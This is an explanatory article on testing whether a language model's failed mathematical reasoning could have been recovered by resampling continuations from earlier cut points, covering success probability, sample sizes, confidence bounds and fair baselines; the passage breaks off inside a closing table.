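# Testing whether a language model's failed reasoning could have been recovered by resampling from an earlier point

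## What it means for a failed line of reasoning to be recoverable

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a mathematics problem, it can write out pages of working and still reach a wrong answer. This can happen in two ways, which often look the same in the finished text. The working may have gone so far astray by some point that nothing the model was likely to write next would have corrected it. Or it may have been sound until one unlucky step, in which case a second attempt from just before that step would probably have reached the right answer.

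Resampling can distinguish recoverable failures from unrecoverable ones. An experimenter cuts the failed text at a chosen point, has the model continue from there many times, and counts how many of the new endings are right. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used this method and found that some failures are recoverable. Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, similarly distinguish wrong answers that come from unlucky sampling from those that persist however many fresh attempts the model gets.

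A *trace* is the full text a model writes while working on one problem in one attempt. A *prefix* is the problem plus the part of the trace that comes before the *cut*. A *continuation* is new text that the model writes from a prefix through to a final answer. (Some papers say trajectory for trace and rollout for continuation.)

### How a model writes

Language models write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Before each token, the model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The scores depend on all the text so far, including what the model has just written. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text.

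A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, the probability of drawing it is

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with four candidate tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the favourite has a probability of 0.637 and the outsider 0.019. Lowering T to 0.5 moves these to 0.869 and 0.001; raising it to 2 gives 0.453 and 0.079.

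Greedy decoding removes chance by always taking the highest-scoring token. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature T shrinks towards zero. At T = 0 the formula divides by zero, so software that offers the setting usually switches to greedy decoding. Under controlled conditions, greedy decoding produces only one ending per prefix, so repeating it can't measure how often that prefix leads to a right answer. The resampling test therefore needs a temperature above zero.

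Most of the traces at issue come from reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working at length before answering, usually after training that rewards correct final answers. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes their output as a thinking passage between special markers, followed by the answer. In the thinking passage, the model often returns to earlier steps, with remarks such as "Wait, I made a mistake!" This passage can be very long on hard mathematics, and *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang et al., 2026) puts the requirement at 128,000 tokens for difficult questions.

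Because sampling is random, a model can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. The usual measure of what repeated attempts can achieve is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@32 of about 81%, so pass@k can be high even when nearly every attempt fails. Correct guesses can also raise pass@k. Bachmann and colleagues found traces that guessed the right answer without using the preceding reasoning, and showed that such guesses inflate pass@k considerably for two small models. Similarly, when a model continues from a prefix, a checker that looks only at the final answer will count a correct guess as a recovery.

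### Success probability

The quantity that resampling estimates is the success probability of a prefix:

V(prefix) = Pr(correct answer | prefix, model, sampling setting, remaining token budget)

V is the probability that the model answers correctly when it continues from a given prefix, which is the problem plus any part of the trace that is kept. Bachmann and colleagues call this the potential of a partial chain of thought, and *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) calls it the continuation value. There are too many possible continuations to compute V exactly, so experimenters sample some and take the fraction that end correctly. When the prefix is the problem alone, V is the *base pass rate*.

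V at any prefix is the average of V over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, with the remaining token budget reduced by one. Each sampled token can therefore raise or lower V. In a failed trace, V starts at the base pass rate and ends at zero, so if the base pass rate was well above zero, some stretch of the text lowered it. The decline need not be steady. Even among traces that correctly solved problems from a 2024 competition, Bachmann and colleagues classed only 15% to 45% as monotonic, depending on the model; the others contained stretches that made success less likely before later text raised its probability again.

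The token budget belongs in the definition because it can determine whether a line of reasoning counts as recoverable. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, cut traces from two small models at a series of points and allowed each continuation 1,024 tokens of reasoning. One model, Ministral-3 3B, seemed to have breakthroughs partway through its traces, where its success rate jumped. When Bulut raised the budget to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from prefixes only 16 tokens long. The apparent breakthroughs were the points where the remaining reasoning became short enough to fit in 1,024 tokens.

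Other experimenters, including Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, hold the total length constant instead, so each continuation gets only the tokens left from the original limit. Their curves for failed traces start high and then drop sharply. This convention works against late cuts, which leave fewer tokens to finish, whereas a constant allowance per continuation favours late cuts, because less work remains. The choice between them could therefore reverse the slope of the curve, even for the same trace cut at the same places.

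### Why "irreversible" is relative to a model

After an early error, a language model can always write "that was wrong, start again", and a correct solution can follow. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) claims that an early local error "cannot be rolled back by the model itself" and may spread through the rest of the reasoning. This is false of the answer, though it is true of the tokens, since ordinary generation cannot delete them.

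Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that softmax gives every token a probability above zero at any temperature, unless a truncation rule removes some tokens. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (0.95, say). Without truncation, and with enough tokens left, every prefix therefore has a nonzero probability of success. But a probability of one in a billion is zero for practical purposes, so it is more useful to ask how likely this particular model is to notice the mistake and repair it.

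An older argument for pessimism, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces to Yann LeCun and others, is that the chance of a text being correct falls exponentially with its length. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token text is right only 0.99^100 of the time, or about 37%. This calculation assumes that every token is equally risky and that errors are never corrected. *Beyond Exponential Decay* replies that models routinely revise earlier text as they go, and that most tokens carry very little risk because the context almost completely determines them.

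Models vary widely in how readily they revise their reasoning. Phan and colleagues inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the thinking passages of four models working on grade-school problems. Three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family openly corrected the mistake in under 6% of cases, while Qwen3-4B did so in 42.7%, on the same problems and mistakes. The R1 models still gave the right final answer in a further 55% to 78% of cases without correcting the error in their working. These also count as recoveries when measured by success probability, which considers only the final answer. According to *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), a model that practises on the openings of failed traces becomes better at recovering from early mistakes. The same prefix can therefore be close to hopeless for a model before such training and much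 less so afterwards.

### Three places where the failure could lie

Take the equation 3(x − 4) − 2(x − 7) = 9, whose solution is x = 7, and an invented trace that gets it wrong:

1. 3(x − 4) = 3x − 12.
2. −2(x − 7) = −2x − 14.
3. Adding these, x − 26 = 9.
4. So x = 35.

Line 2 contains a sign error, since the last term should be +14. Lines 3 and 4 follow correctly from line 2. Line 2 is therefore the *first error*, the earliest step that a judge or checker would mark as invalid. The equation and line 1 together are the *last valid prefix*.

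*Early-error determinism* is the claim that what happens early in a trace determines that it will fail. The cause could be the problem, the prefix before the error, or the error itself. Testing each possibility requires cutting the trace at a different point and resampling from there.

| Reading | Where the failure lies | Cut that tests it | Text kept in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem reading | The model almost never solves this problem | From the problem alone | The equation |
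| Prefix reading | The valid text before the error already leads to failure | From the last valid prefix | The equation and line 1 |
| Error reading | Once the error is on the page, the model almost never recovers | With the error kept | The equation, line 1 and line 2 |

In each case, a success probability well above zero from the cut in that row refutes the reading.

A line of reasoning may be unrecoverable because the problem itself is too hard for the model. Subhnil and colleagues call this a capability gap, and it was the most frequent kind of failure among the wrong traces of two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics. They note that the label means only that sampled continuations did not succeed under their protocol. The token limit can affect that result. When Bulut restarted two models from scratch on problems that were not immediately easy, the share Ministral-3 solved rose from 0% with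 1,024 tokens to 79% with 8,192, while Gemma-4 E4B stayed at 10% to 12%. With only 1,024 tokens, Ministral-3's failures would have seemed to prove that the problems were beyond it.

The prefix reading attributes the failure to text in which a checker finds no error. This can be reasonable, because a valid step can still be a poor choice. A model might start listing hundreds of cases by hand, each one correct, and run out of tokens before the end. Bachmann and colleagues describe tangents, approaches that look promising but lead to a dead end, and these can remove most of a trace's chance of success. This explanation is implausible for line 1 of the algebra example, because almost any solution would include that line.

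People who say that early mistakes doom a trace usually have the error reading in mind. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a trap as an early wrong commitment that the model elaborates on but never revises, even when it stops to check its work. In the example, a model that reached x = 35 could substitute it back, get 37 where the equation has 9, and look for the slip, but the error reading predicts that it almost never will. To test this, the experimenter has to leave line 2 in place. Some experimenters do this with a planted error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step of a correct trace, cut the trace directly after that step and let the model continue. The model corrected the altered step in 27% of the continuations.

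Evidence that an early error lowers accuracy does not show that the error decides the outcome. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* that final accuracy is 40% lower when the first reasoning step is incorrect. They judged a first step by making the model answer straight after it, so a valid but unfinished step could also count as incorrect. In a cleaner experiment, they gave the model a nearly complete correct solution as its first step, or the same solution with a wrong final number. The wrong number lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% in one model and from 71.4% to 37.0% in another. Both models still got more than a quarter of the answers right with the error in the text, so failure was far from certain.

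Success when resampling from the last valid prefix refutes the prefix reading but is not evidence against the error reading, because the error is removed before resampling begins. Chen and colleagues recommend restarting just before the trap, so their account predicts that a trace will recover from there.

It also does not refute the problem reading, because a valid prefix may contain a step that the model rarely finds. Suppose the model finds the step in one attempt out of 200 and then solves the problem half the time. The success probability from that prefix is 0.5, but this route adds only 0.0025 to the base pass rate, and the model still almost never solves the problem. Bachmann and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by giving a weaker model the first fifth of a stronger model's trace, after which it solved problems it had been unable to solve. The effect may be uncommon within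 a model's own traces. Bulut compared continuing from a prefix with starting afresh on the same total number of tokens, and the prefix supplied something that a fresh start could not in only 1 of 178 problem-model pairs. Both models were small, though, and the rarity of the effect there does not remove the need to measure the base pass rate.

The base pass rate matters just as much when the continuations fail. If all twenty continuations from line 1 reached wrong answers, there would be no reason to think line 1 caused the failures unless the model did better when given only the equation.

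## Resampling from the last valid step: the procedure and its first result

Zhu and colleagues tested the prefix reading by resampling failed traces from just before the error. Some traces recovered, and they concluded that early failures "do not uniquely determine reasoning outcomes".

The traces came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that learned to reason by imitating the output of a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. It dates from early 2025 and is far weaker than current models. The problems came from two American school mathematics competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME. The paper's other experiments used 40 AMC problems from 2023 and 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, and this one probably used the same 100.

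### How they chose the cut

The authors split each trace into segments at each blank line. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model from Google, then labelled each segment valid or invalid, and people checked the labels. The paper does not report how often the checkers disagreed with Gemini. A *failure onset* is an invalid segment directly after a valid one.

For a trace with an onset at segment k, they kept everything through segment k − 1 and had the model continue from there several times, with random sampling. If at least one continuation ended in the right answer, they called the trace locally recoverable.

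In the algebra example from the previous section, the onset is line 2 when each line is its own segment. The trace would be locally recoverable if at least one of twenty continuations from line 1 reached x = 7.

Real segments are longer than one line. One plotted trace has about 9,000 tokens in 15 segments, or roughly 600 tokens each. If the error comes at the end of such a segment, the cut also removes hundreds of tokens of sound work, perhaps including the choice of method. Success then shows that the model can solve the problem from a point well before the error, which may be easier than solving it from the step just before the error.

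The definition of an onset also leaves it unclear where to cut some traces. Labels can switch back and forth between valid and invalid, so a trace can have several onsets, and the authors do not say which one they used. A trace whose first segment is invalid has no onset, because no valid segment precedes it.

### Early errors and long endings

More than 85% of onsets fell in the first 30% of the trace, and they coincided with spikes in the model's uncertainty about the next token. Of the failed traces, 43.5% contained exactly one invalid segment. Failed traces were also longer, with a median of 14 segments against 9 for correct ones. According to the authors, most of the extra text came after the onset, in what they call an "epistemic spiral", as the model kept building plausible-looking reasoning on a false premise.

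The 85% figure makes the errors look earlier than they were. The authors measure where an error begins as a fraction of the whole trace, including everything the model wrote after the error. An error in segment 4 of a 14-segment trace comes 29% of the way through. If the model had stopped after 9 segments, the same error would have come 44% of the way through.

First errors would also cluster near the start if every segment were equally risky, because a first error can only come late if all the earlier segments are error-free. Suppose each segment has a 20% chance of containing the first error, given that none has occurred yet. Then 62% of first errors in 14-segment traces would fall in the first four segments. The observed share is higher, so early segments may well be riskier than late ones, but the difference is smaller than a comparison of 85% with 30% suggests.

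*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) provides some support for early concentration without relying on a judge's labels. It measures where a base model and a stronger reasoning model disagree. The disagreement is concentrated in a few tokens, mostly early in the text and at steps that involve planning.

It is less clear that the errors made the traces longer, because hard problems could cause both long traces and failures, and Zhu and colleagues did not compare right and wrong traces on the same problem. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that difficulty makes some models' answers longer. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck repeating itself in 51% of its answers to hard AIME problems and 13% of those to easy ones.

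### How many traces recovered

Zhu and colleagues report that more than 20% of traces were locally recoverable. This is a share of all the traces in their chart, including those that were correct to begin with. Among the failed traces alone, 29% were locally recoverable.

| Outcome | Share of all traces | Number, if there were 98 traces | Share of failed traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always correct | 26.5% | 26 | – |
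| Recovered | 21.4% | 21 | 29% |
| Never recovered | 52.0% | 51 | 71% |

The authors do not state how many traces they used. The total of 98 is inferred as the smallest number that produces every percentage in the chart, and it would mean about one trace per problem. The same reasoning gives 62 failed traces for their chart of invalid segments, ten fewer than the 72 here. The other ten may have no onset, in which case it is unclear where the authors cut them.

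They also do not state the temperature or how many continuations they sampled per trace. The recovered share rose from 5.1% to 14.3%, then 20.4% and finally 21.4% as sampling went on, but the chart's horizontal axis shows only the percentage of sampling completed, so the final figure could reflect four continuations per trace or a hundred. The number matters because a trace counts as recovered after one success, so more continuations can raise the share but not lower it. By comparison, Jeon and colleagues sampled 16 continuations from each of ten cuts per trace, and *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* used 32 from each of nine.

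The missing numbers hardly matter for the traces that recovered, because a single correct continuation is enough to refute the prefix reading for that trace. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain many of the AIME recoveries, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The authors add that many failures come from a particular choice of continuation rather than from missing knowledge. That is a fair conclusion about the recovered traces, since the model produced all the remaining steps at least once.

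The paper's claim that early failures do not determine outcomes goes further than its experiment supports. Every continuation started before the onset of the error, so the result does not rule out that the error, once made, determines the outcome.

### What counts as an invalid segment

In one passage, Zhu and colleagues define an invalid segment as one with an error that "prevents reaching the correct final answer". In another, they define it as one that is not logically valid given the problem and the preceding segments.

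A solution in their appendix shows that the two definitions can disagree. Partway through a geometry problem, the model multiplies 6084 by 1269 and gets 7,718,596 instead of 7,720,596. This error leaves 10,892,000 under a square root, but the model treats the number as 10,890,000, takes the root as 3300, and reaches the correct answer, 113. The multiplication is an error in logic, but it doesn't count as an error under the other definition because it did not prevent the right answer.

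Defining errors by their outcome is partly circular because it excludes errors that the model later fixes or that turn out to be harmless. A judge who applied this definition strictly would therefore find that early errors always lead to failure. To measure how dangerous early errors are, an experimenter would also have to count those in traces that reach the correct answer.

The circularity also affects the recovery test. Under the outcome definition, the judge should accept every segment after which the problem is still solvable. Resampling from the last valid segment therefore starts where the judge rated the problem solvable, so some successes are unsurprising. The test is still informative, because Gemini's ratings may not match what a model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve. From most of the cuts, the small model never reached the right answer.

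The logical definition has a different drawback. In the algebra example, lines 3 and 4 follow correctly from the wrong line 2, so a judge could label both valid even though the error in line 2 spoils them. This would explain how 43.5% of failed traces could have only one invalid segment, when the median failed trace had 14 segments and, according to the authors, many of those elaborated on a mistake.

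### A possible change of decoding method

A continuation may succeed where the original trace failed because of a different random draw or a different decoding method. Zhu and colleagues report a temperature of 0.0 for "all experiments", which means greedy decoding. But they describe the continuations as randomly sampled, so those must have had a higher temperature. If the original traces were greedy, the continuations differed from them in decoding method as well as in the draw.

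This could matter a lot for the model they chose. Pipis and colleagues found that the same model looped in 76% of its greedy answers to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, counting an answer as looping if the same long sequence appeared at least 20 times. Looping became less common as they raised the temperature. DeepSeek, which made the model, recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for the R1 series "to prevent endless repetitions". *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that switching from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.6 raised accuracy, mainly by reducing repetition.

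Some of the 21 recovered traces may therefore have recovered because sampling kept the model out of a loop. Zhu and colleagues describe the text after an onset as coherent, which suggests that word-for-word repetition was not typical of their failures. But a loop can look like coherent reasoning. Pipis and colleagues describe a greedy trace in which OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake in a counting problem, reached a contradiction and noticed it. The model then restarted the analysis several times, making the same mistake and reaching the same contradiction each time. Zhu and colleagues print a similar failure, in which the model keeps switching between checking its arithmetic and trying new methods until it runs out of tokens.

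Generating the original traces at the same temperature as the continuations would fix this. Without that change, the 29% mixes the effect of a second try with the effect of a better temperature.

The mixture may also differ between models. Pipis and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter version of their model looped in 37% of its greedy answers, about half as often as the small one. Larger models also solve more problems, so their remaining failures may be on harder ones. Zhu and colleagues tested GUARD, their method for redirecting a trace at uncertain points, on models of up to 32 billion parameters but analysed failures only in the smallest. The share of failures that are recoverable could be higher or lower in a larger model.

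### No comparison with a fresh start

Zhu and colleagues do not report how often the model solved the failed problems when it restarted from scratch. Some of the recovered traces may therefore come from problems the model would often solve on a fresh attempt.

The paper's comparison of GUARD with other methods gives a rough idea of how many failed problems fresh attempts can solve. The same small model attempted each problem four times from the beginning, and its most common answer counted. Compared with a single attempt, this raised accuracy from 20% to 30% on AIME 2024, from 13.3% to 20% on AIME 2025, and from 57% to 67.5% on the AMC. Over all 100 problems, the number of right answers rose from about 33 to 42. A vote can only produce the right answer if at least one attempt does, so four fresh attempts solved at least nine of the 67 or so problems that a single attempt failed. The true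 number is probably higher, because voting discards right answers that are in the minority.

Comparing the success rate at each cut with the base pass rate would show whether the valid text had raised or already lowered the chance of success. Jeon and colleagues make this comparison in their own experiment by also measuring the success rate from the question alone.

### The traces that never recovered

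Some of the 71% of failed traces that never recovered may still have been recoverable. For example, a prefix with a 5% chance of success per continuation produces no successes in eight continuations about two times in three.

Many of these traces may belong to problems that the model could hardly ever solve. It got only 13% to 20% of AIME problems right on a single attempt.

Others may have run out of tokens. The main experiments had a limit of 10,000 tokens, and the model's answers to AIME 2024 problems averaged 8,900, so many must have come close to the limit. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reports averages of 18,021 tokens for the same model on AIME 2024 and 13,311 on the 2023 AMC. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether a continuation got a new token limit or only the tokens left from the original one, which might have been too few.

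The judge may also have missed an error in the supposedly valid prefix. The model would then have had to correct that error to succeed.

Finally, one model may succeed from a prefix where another fails. Pipis and colleagues cut a trace by OpenThinker3-1.5B just before its final loop and generated five greedy continuations from there, all of which got stuck again. They then gave the same prefix to QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output OpenThinker3-1.5B had been trained to imitate. It avoided the loop all five times, producing two distinct texts, one of which reached the correct answer while the other missed a case.

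Temperature also affected the results. From the same prefix, Pipis and colleagues sampled 50 continuations of 2,000 tokens from each model and had GPT-5 check them for the key insights the problem requires. At a temperature of 0.7, one of the small model's continuations contained such an insight, compared with 34 of the larger model's. At a temperature of 1, the counts were 8 and 32, respectively. An experimenter who sampled only a few continuations at 0.7 would probably have concluded that the small model could not recover this trace.

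## How many continuations to sample, and what the resulting share means

The recoverable share depends on how many continuations the experimenter samples, because one success is enough. If each of K continuations succeeds independently with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

This is the pass@k formula applied to a prefix instead of a whole problem. Its average over the failed traces is the expected recoverable share.

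### The same traces can give very different shares

In a hypothetical set of 100 failed traces, each cut at its last valid prefix, 60 have effectively no chance of success, 20 have a 2% chance per continuation, and 20 have a 30% chance. With four continuations per trace, a trace with a 30% chance recovers 76% of the time and one with a 2% chance recovers 8% of the time, so about 17 of the 100 recover. The expected number rises to 25 with 16 continuations and 35 with 64, even though the model and the traces are the same.

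Very different sets of traces can also produce the same share. The last column of this table shows 100 traces that each have a 4.5% chance.

| Continuations per trace | 60 traces at 0%, 20 at 2%, 20 at 30% | 100 traces at 4.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 17% | 17% |
| 16 | 25% | 52% |
| 64 | 35% | 95% |

At K = 4 the two sets look identical, even though resampling could recover every failure in one and only a minority in the other. A recoverable share reported without K therefore shows only that some traces recovered.

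In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how the share of traces with at least one correct continuation rises with K, the number of continuations sampled. A cliff token is one where the success probability drops sharply, by more than sampling noise would explain. For each of 21 wrong traces by Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics, they kept the first cliff token and sampled 64 new continuations. On average, 23% of the continuations were correct. The share of traces with at least one correct continuation was 52% at K = 4, 72% at K = 16 and 86% at K = 64. If every continuation had had the same 23% chance in every trace, the share would have been 65% at K = 4 and 98% at K = 16. The slower rise means that the traces differed widely in their chance of recovery, and three had no correct continuation among the 64.

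A large K can also hide a real difference between two cuts. For Qwen3-0.6B on the same benchmark, 63% of continuations were right when the cut came just before the cliff token, compared with 38% when it came just after. By K = 32, the recoverable share was 100% for both. The average success rate doesn't have this problem because its expected value doesn't depend on K.

Some experimenters require a minimum success rate instead of a single success, and then sampling more continuations can lower the share counted as recoverable. Subhnil and colleagues treat a prefix as unrecoverable if the success rate is at most 10% there and at every later prefix they test. One success in eight continuations (12.5%) exceeds that threshold, but one in 16 (6.25%) does not. A prefix with a true success probability of 5% would therefore exceed it about 34% of the time with eight continuations and 19% with 16.

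The protocol also used greedy decoding for one continuation in each set. If that one is right and all the sampled ones are wrong, the prefix passes the threshold at K = 8 but not at K = 16. Agreement with a reference based on deeper sampling was 0.638 at K = 8 and 0.754 at K = 16, so the protocol may misclassify many traces even with 16 continuations per prefix.

### What zero successes prove

When all K continuations fail, p may still be well above zero. The usual way to limit it is to find the value of p at which K straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^K = 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

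p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

The bound is 31% for K = 8, 17% for K = 16, 12% for K = 24 and 4.6% for K = 64. For larger K it is roughly 3/K. Eight failures in a row are compatible with a prefix from which the model succeeds almost a third of the time. Bringing the bound on p below 5% takes 59 straight failures, and bringing it below 1% takes 299.

Approximate formulas can give a tighter bound than this exact one. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, certify a point of no return for a software agent only if the upper bound on its chance of success is below 15%. They use the Wilson interval, which meets that threshold after 16 straight failures, while the exact formula would require 19.

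The bound applies to one trace at a time. In the 100-trace example, about 83 traces have no successful continuations at K = 4, but 23 of those have some chance of success.

The number of continuations to sample, K, depends on the smallest success probability that matters. Someone who plans to retry at most eight times has little use for a prefix that succeeds once in 200 attempts. But an experimenter who wants to argue that a failure was already determined has to rule out small success probabilities, which four or eight continuations cannot do.

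Saving compute is a weak reason to choose a small K when each trace has only one cut. Sampling 64 continuations from a cut halfway through a 1,000-token trace takes about 32,000 tokens. Ko and colleagues sampled 64 continuations from every token position, which takes about 64 × T²/2 tokens for a trace of T tokens, or 32 million for a 1,000-token trace, a thousand times as many. They used 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 traces. For experiments with many cuts, Shen and colleagues compromise by sampling eight continuations at each cut and up to 32 where the success rate seems to drop most.

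### Reporting the whole distribution

The best thing to publish is the number of successes for each trace, together with the number of continuations. Anyone can then calculate the share at a smaller K. If a trace had c successes in n continuations, the chance that K of them chosen at random include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One run with 64 continuations per trace therefore gives the whole curve from K = 1 to K = 64. A histogram of the success rates would also separate the two sets in the table above, although at small K sampling noise makes the rates look more spread out than they are.

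The share also needs an interval that reflects both the choice of traces and the randomness in the continuations. Ko and colleagues use a two-level bootstrap, in which they draw traces at random with replacement, redraw the 64 outcomes within each trace, and repeat this 10,000 times. Their 86% share for Llama-3.1-8B has a 95% interval from 62% to 95%. Most of that width comes from having only 21 traces, so sampling more continuations from each would barely narrow it. Even with 100 failed traces, 20 recoveries give an interval of roughly 13% to 29% by the standard binomial calculation, regardless of K.

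Traces from the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. Subhnil and colleagues resample whole problems for this reason.

### Comparing with a fresh start

If the model solves a problem on 20% of fresh attempts, at least one of 16 fresh attempts will succeed 97% of the time. A failed trace on that problem would almost certainly count as recoverable at K = 16 even if its prefix had no effect on the success rate. The experimenter should therefore also sample K continuations from the problem alone. If the two success rates are the same, the "locally recoverable" share measures only pass@K, the chance that at least one of K fresh attempts succeeds.

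The comparison is fair only if the fresh attempts get as many tokens as remained at the cut. Shen and colleagues arrange this without new sampling. They had already run each task eight times from the beginning, so they count how many of those runs succeeded within the budget left at the cut, and they call this the restart value. They also compare continuations from an empty prefix with the original runs, since a difference would point to a fault in the resampling set-up, such as a changed prompt.

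Another option is to leave out problems the model has little chance of solving. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* used only the 131 of 500 questions that each of its five models had answered both correctly and incorrectly in 32 attempts. Shen and colleagues used a stricter filter, keeping only the 21 of 150 tasks that the agent solved between two and six times out of eight. A low recovery rate in such a sample is harder to attribute to the difficulty of the problems, but the result no longer covers the problems on which the model fails most often.

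### Comparing with other cuts and other traces

Suppose the model succeeds 30% of the time when resampled from just before an error marked by the judge. This would be less interesting if it also succeeded 30% of the time from random points in failed traces, because the marked points would then be no easier to recover from than random ones. The random points should cover the same range of depths as the marked ones, since success usually becomes less likely towards the end of a failed trace.

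The length of a prefix can also matter. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared recovery under three conditions: no prefix, the opening of the model's own solution to the original version of a problem, and the opening of a reference solution. Both openings stopped after the first displayed equation, if there was one. The reference openings produced more recoveries, and a separate check ruled out length as the explanation.

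Correct traces cut at the same depth show how often continuations from an ordinary prefix succeed. They should come from the same problems as the failed traces, because differences in difficulty can create a gap in success rates even when the prefixes have no effect. For example, if a model attempts two problems equally often and solves one 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time, most failed traces will come from the harder problem. Continuations will then succeed 32% of the time on average from failed traces and 68% from correct ones.

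Ko and colleagues also cut correct traces at their first cliff token. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, removing the token raised the success rate from 51% to 71% in ten correct traces and from 23% to 60% in the failed ones. Sharp drops in the success rate therefore also occur in traces that reach the correct answer. But they generated only one trace per problem, so the correct and failed traces come from different problems, and the differences between them may partly reflect problem difficulty.

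### Sampling again after choosing a cut

An experimenter who tries many cuts and reports the success rate of the best one will usually overestimate that cut's true success probability. If the true probability is 20% at each of 20 cuts, and the experimenter samples eight continuations from each, there is a 69% chance that sampling noise alone will produce a success rate of 50% or more for at least one cut.

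Sampling new continuations from the chosen cut removes this bias, provided that the final estimate excludes the old ones, as it did in Ko and colleagues' work. Shen and colleagues instead added new continuations to the first eight until they had 32, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With the extra samples, the drop that had looked largest shrank so much in 34 of their 47 failed runs that a different drop became the largest.

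Even with fresh samples, the measured recovery rate depends on which traces the experimenter includes. Ko and colleagues report that every failed trace with a cliff token recovered within 64 continuations when they cut it just before the token. This follows largely from how they chose the cuts. They counted a token as a cliff only if the measured success rate dropped by at least 18 percentage points, so the rate before it was at least 18%. A prefix with an 18% chance of success fails 64 times in a row about three times in a million. The result also excludes failed traces without a cliff token. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, the average success rate before the token was 60% among failed traces that had one, and 43% across all failed traces when they counted the rest as zero.

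### Keeping the temperature and token limit fair

The continuations should use the same temperature and truncation rules as the original traces, because otherwise a recovery may come from better settings. Ko and colleagues used each model's recommended settings for both.

The token limit for continuations is easier to get wrong. In the same study, traces on AIME problems could run to 8,192 tokens but continuations only to 4,096. Subhnil and colleagues allowed about 16,000 tokens for a trace and 4,096 for a continuation. A model that needs 6,000 more tokens after an early cut would fail every time in both studies, even if its reasoning was sound. This may have inflated the number of problems that Subhnil and colleagues classed as beyond the model, because that class also requires continuations from the problem alone to fail.

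It is better to record each continuation as right, wrong or unfinished, and to extend the unfinished ones where possible. If 16 continuations produce six wrong answers and ten are unfinished, the experimenter has seen only six failures. The upper bound on p is then 39% instead of 17%, and even that assumes the unfinished continuations would have done no better than the finished ones. Shen and colleagues ran their initial cuts with both the remaining budget and the full one, which separates failures caused by less promising reasoning from failures caused by too little room to finish.

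### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Lucky guesses also count as recoveries, and sampling more continuations makes them more likely. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time, so at least one of four continuations will be right 68% of the time. With 16 continuations, this rises to 99%. A study of such questions could therefore classify nearly every failure as recoverable even if resampling never improved the model's reasoning.

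Guessing is a realistic concern for small models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in Zhu and colleagues' paper scores 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. To show that a prefix supports more than guessing on such a test, the experimenter could require at least eight correct answers from 16 continuations, which random guessing achieves 2.7% of the time.

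Questions with open numerical answers reduce the problem, but a continuation can still reach the right number through an invalid argument. Subhnil and colleagues count these cases as successes. Someone has to read a sample of the successful continuations, or have a judge check them, to estimate how many contain a valid solution.

Grading errors can also inflate the share. Subhnil and colleagues found that their stored labels marked some correct answers wrong, for example when the model wrote "true" and the reference answer was "yes". Such a trace never failed, but its continuations may well be counted as recoveries if the grader accepts their wording. Correcting the labels changed the proportions of their failure types by at most 0.6 percentage points, but the effect could be larger in a small sample.

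### From the share to early-error determinism

The recoverable share measured from the last valid prefix is mainly evidence about whether the valid text before the error already leads to failure. To interpret that share, the experimenter also needs the model's success rate when it starts from the problem alone.

| Success rate from the problem alone | Success rate from the last valid prefix | What follows |
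| --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | The problem and prefix readings are both wrong for these traces |
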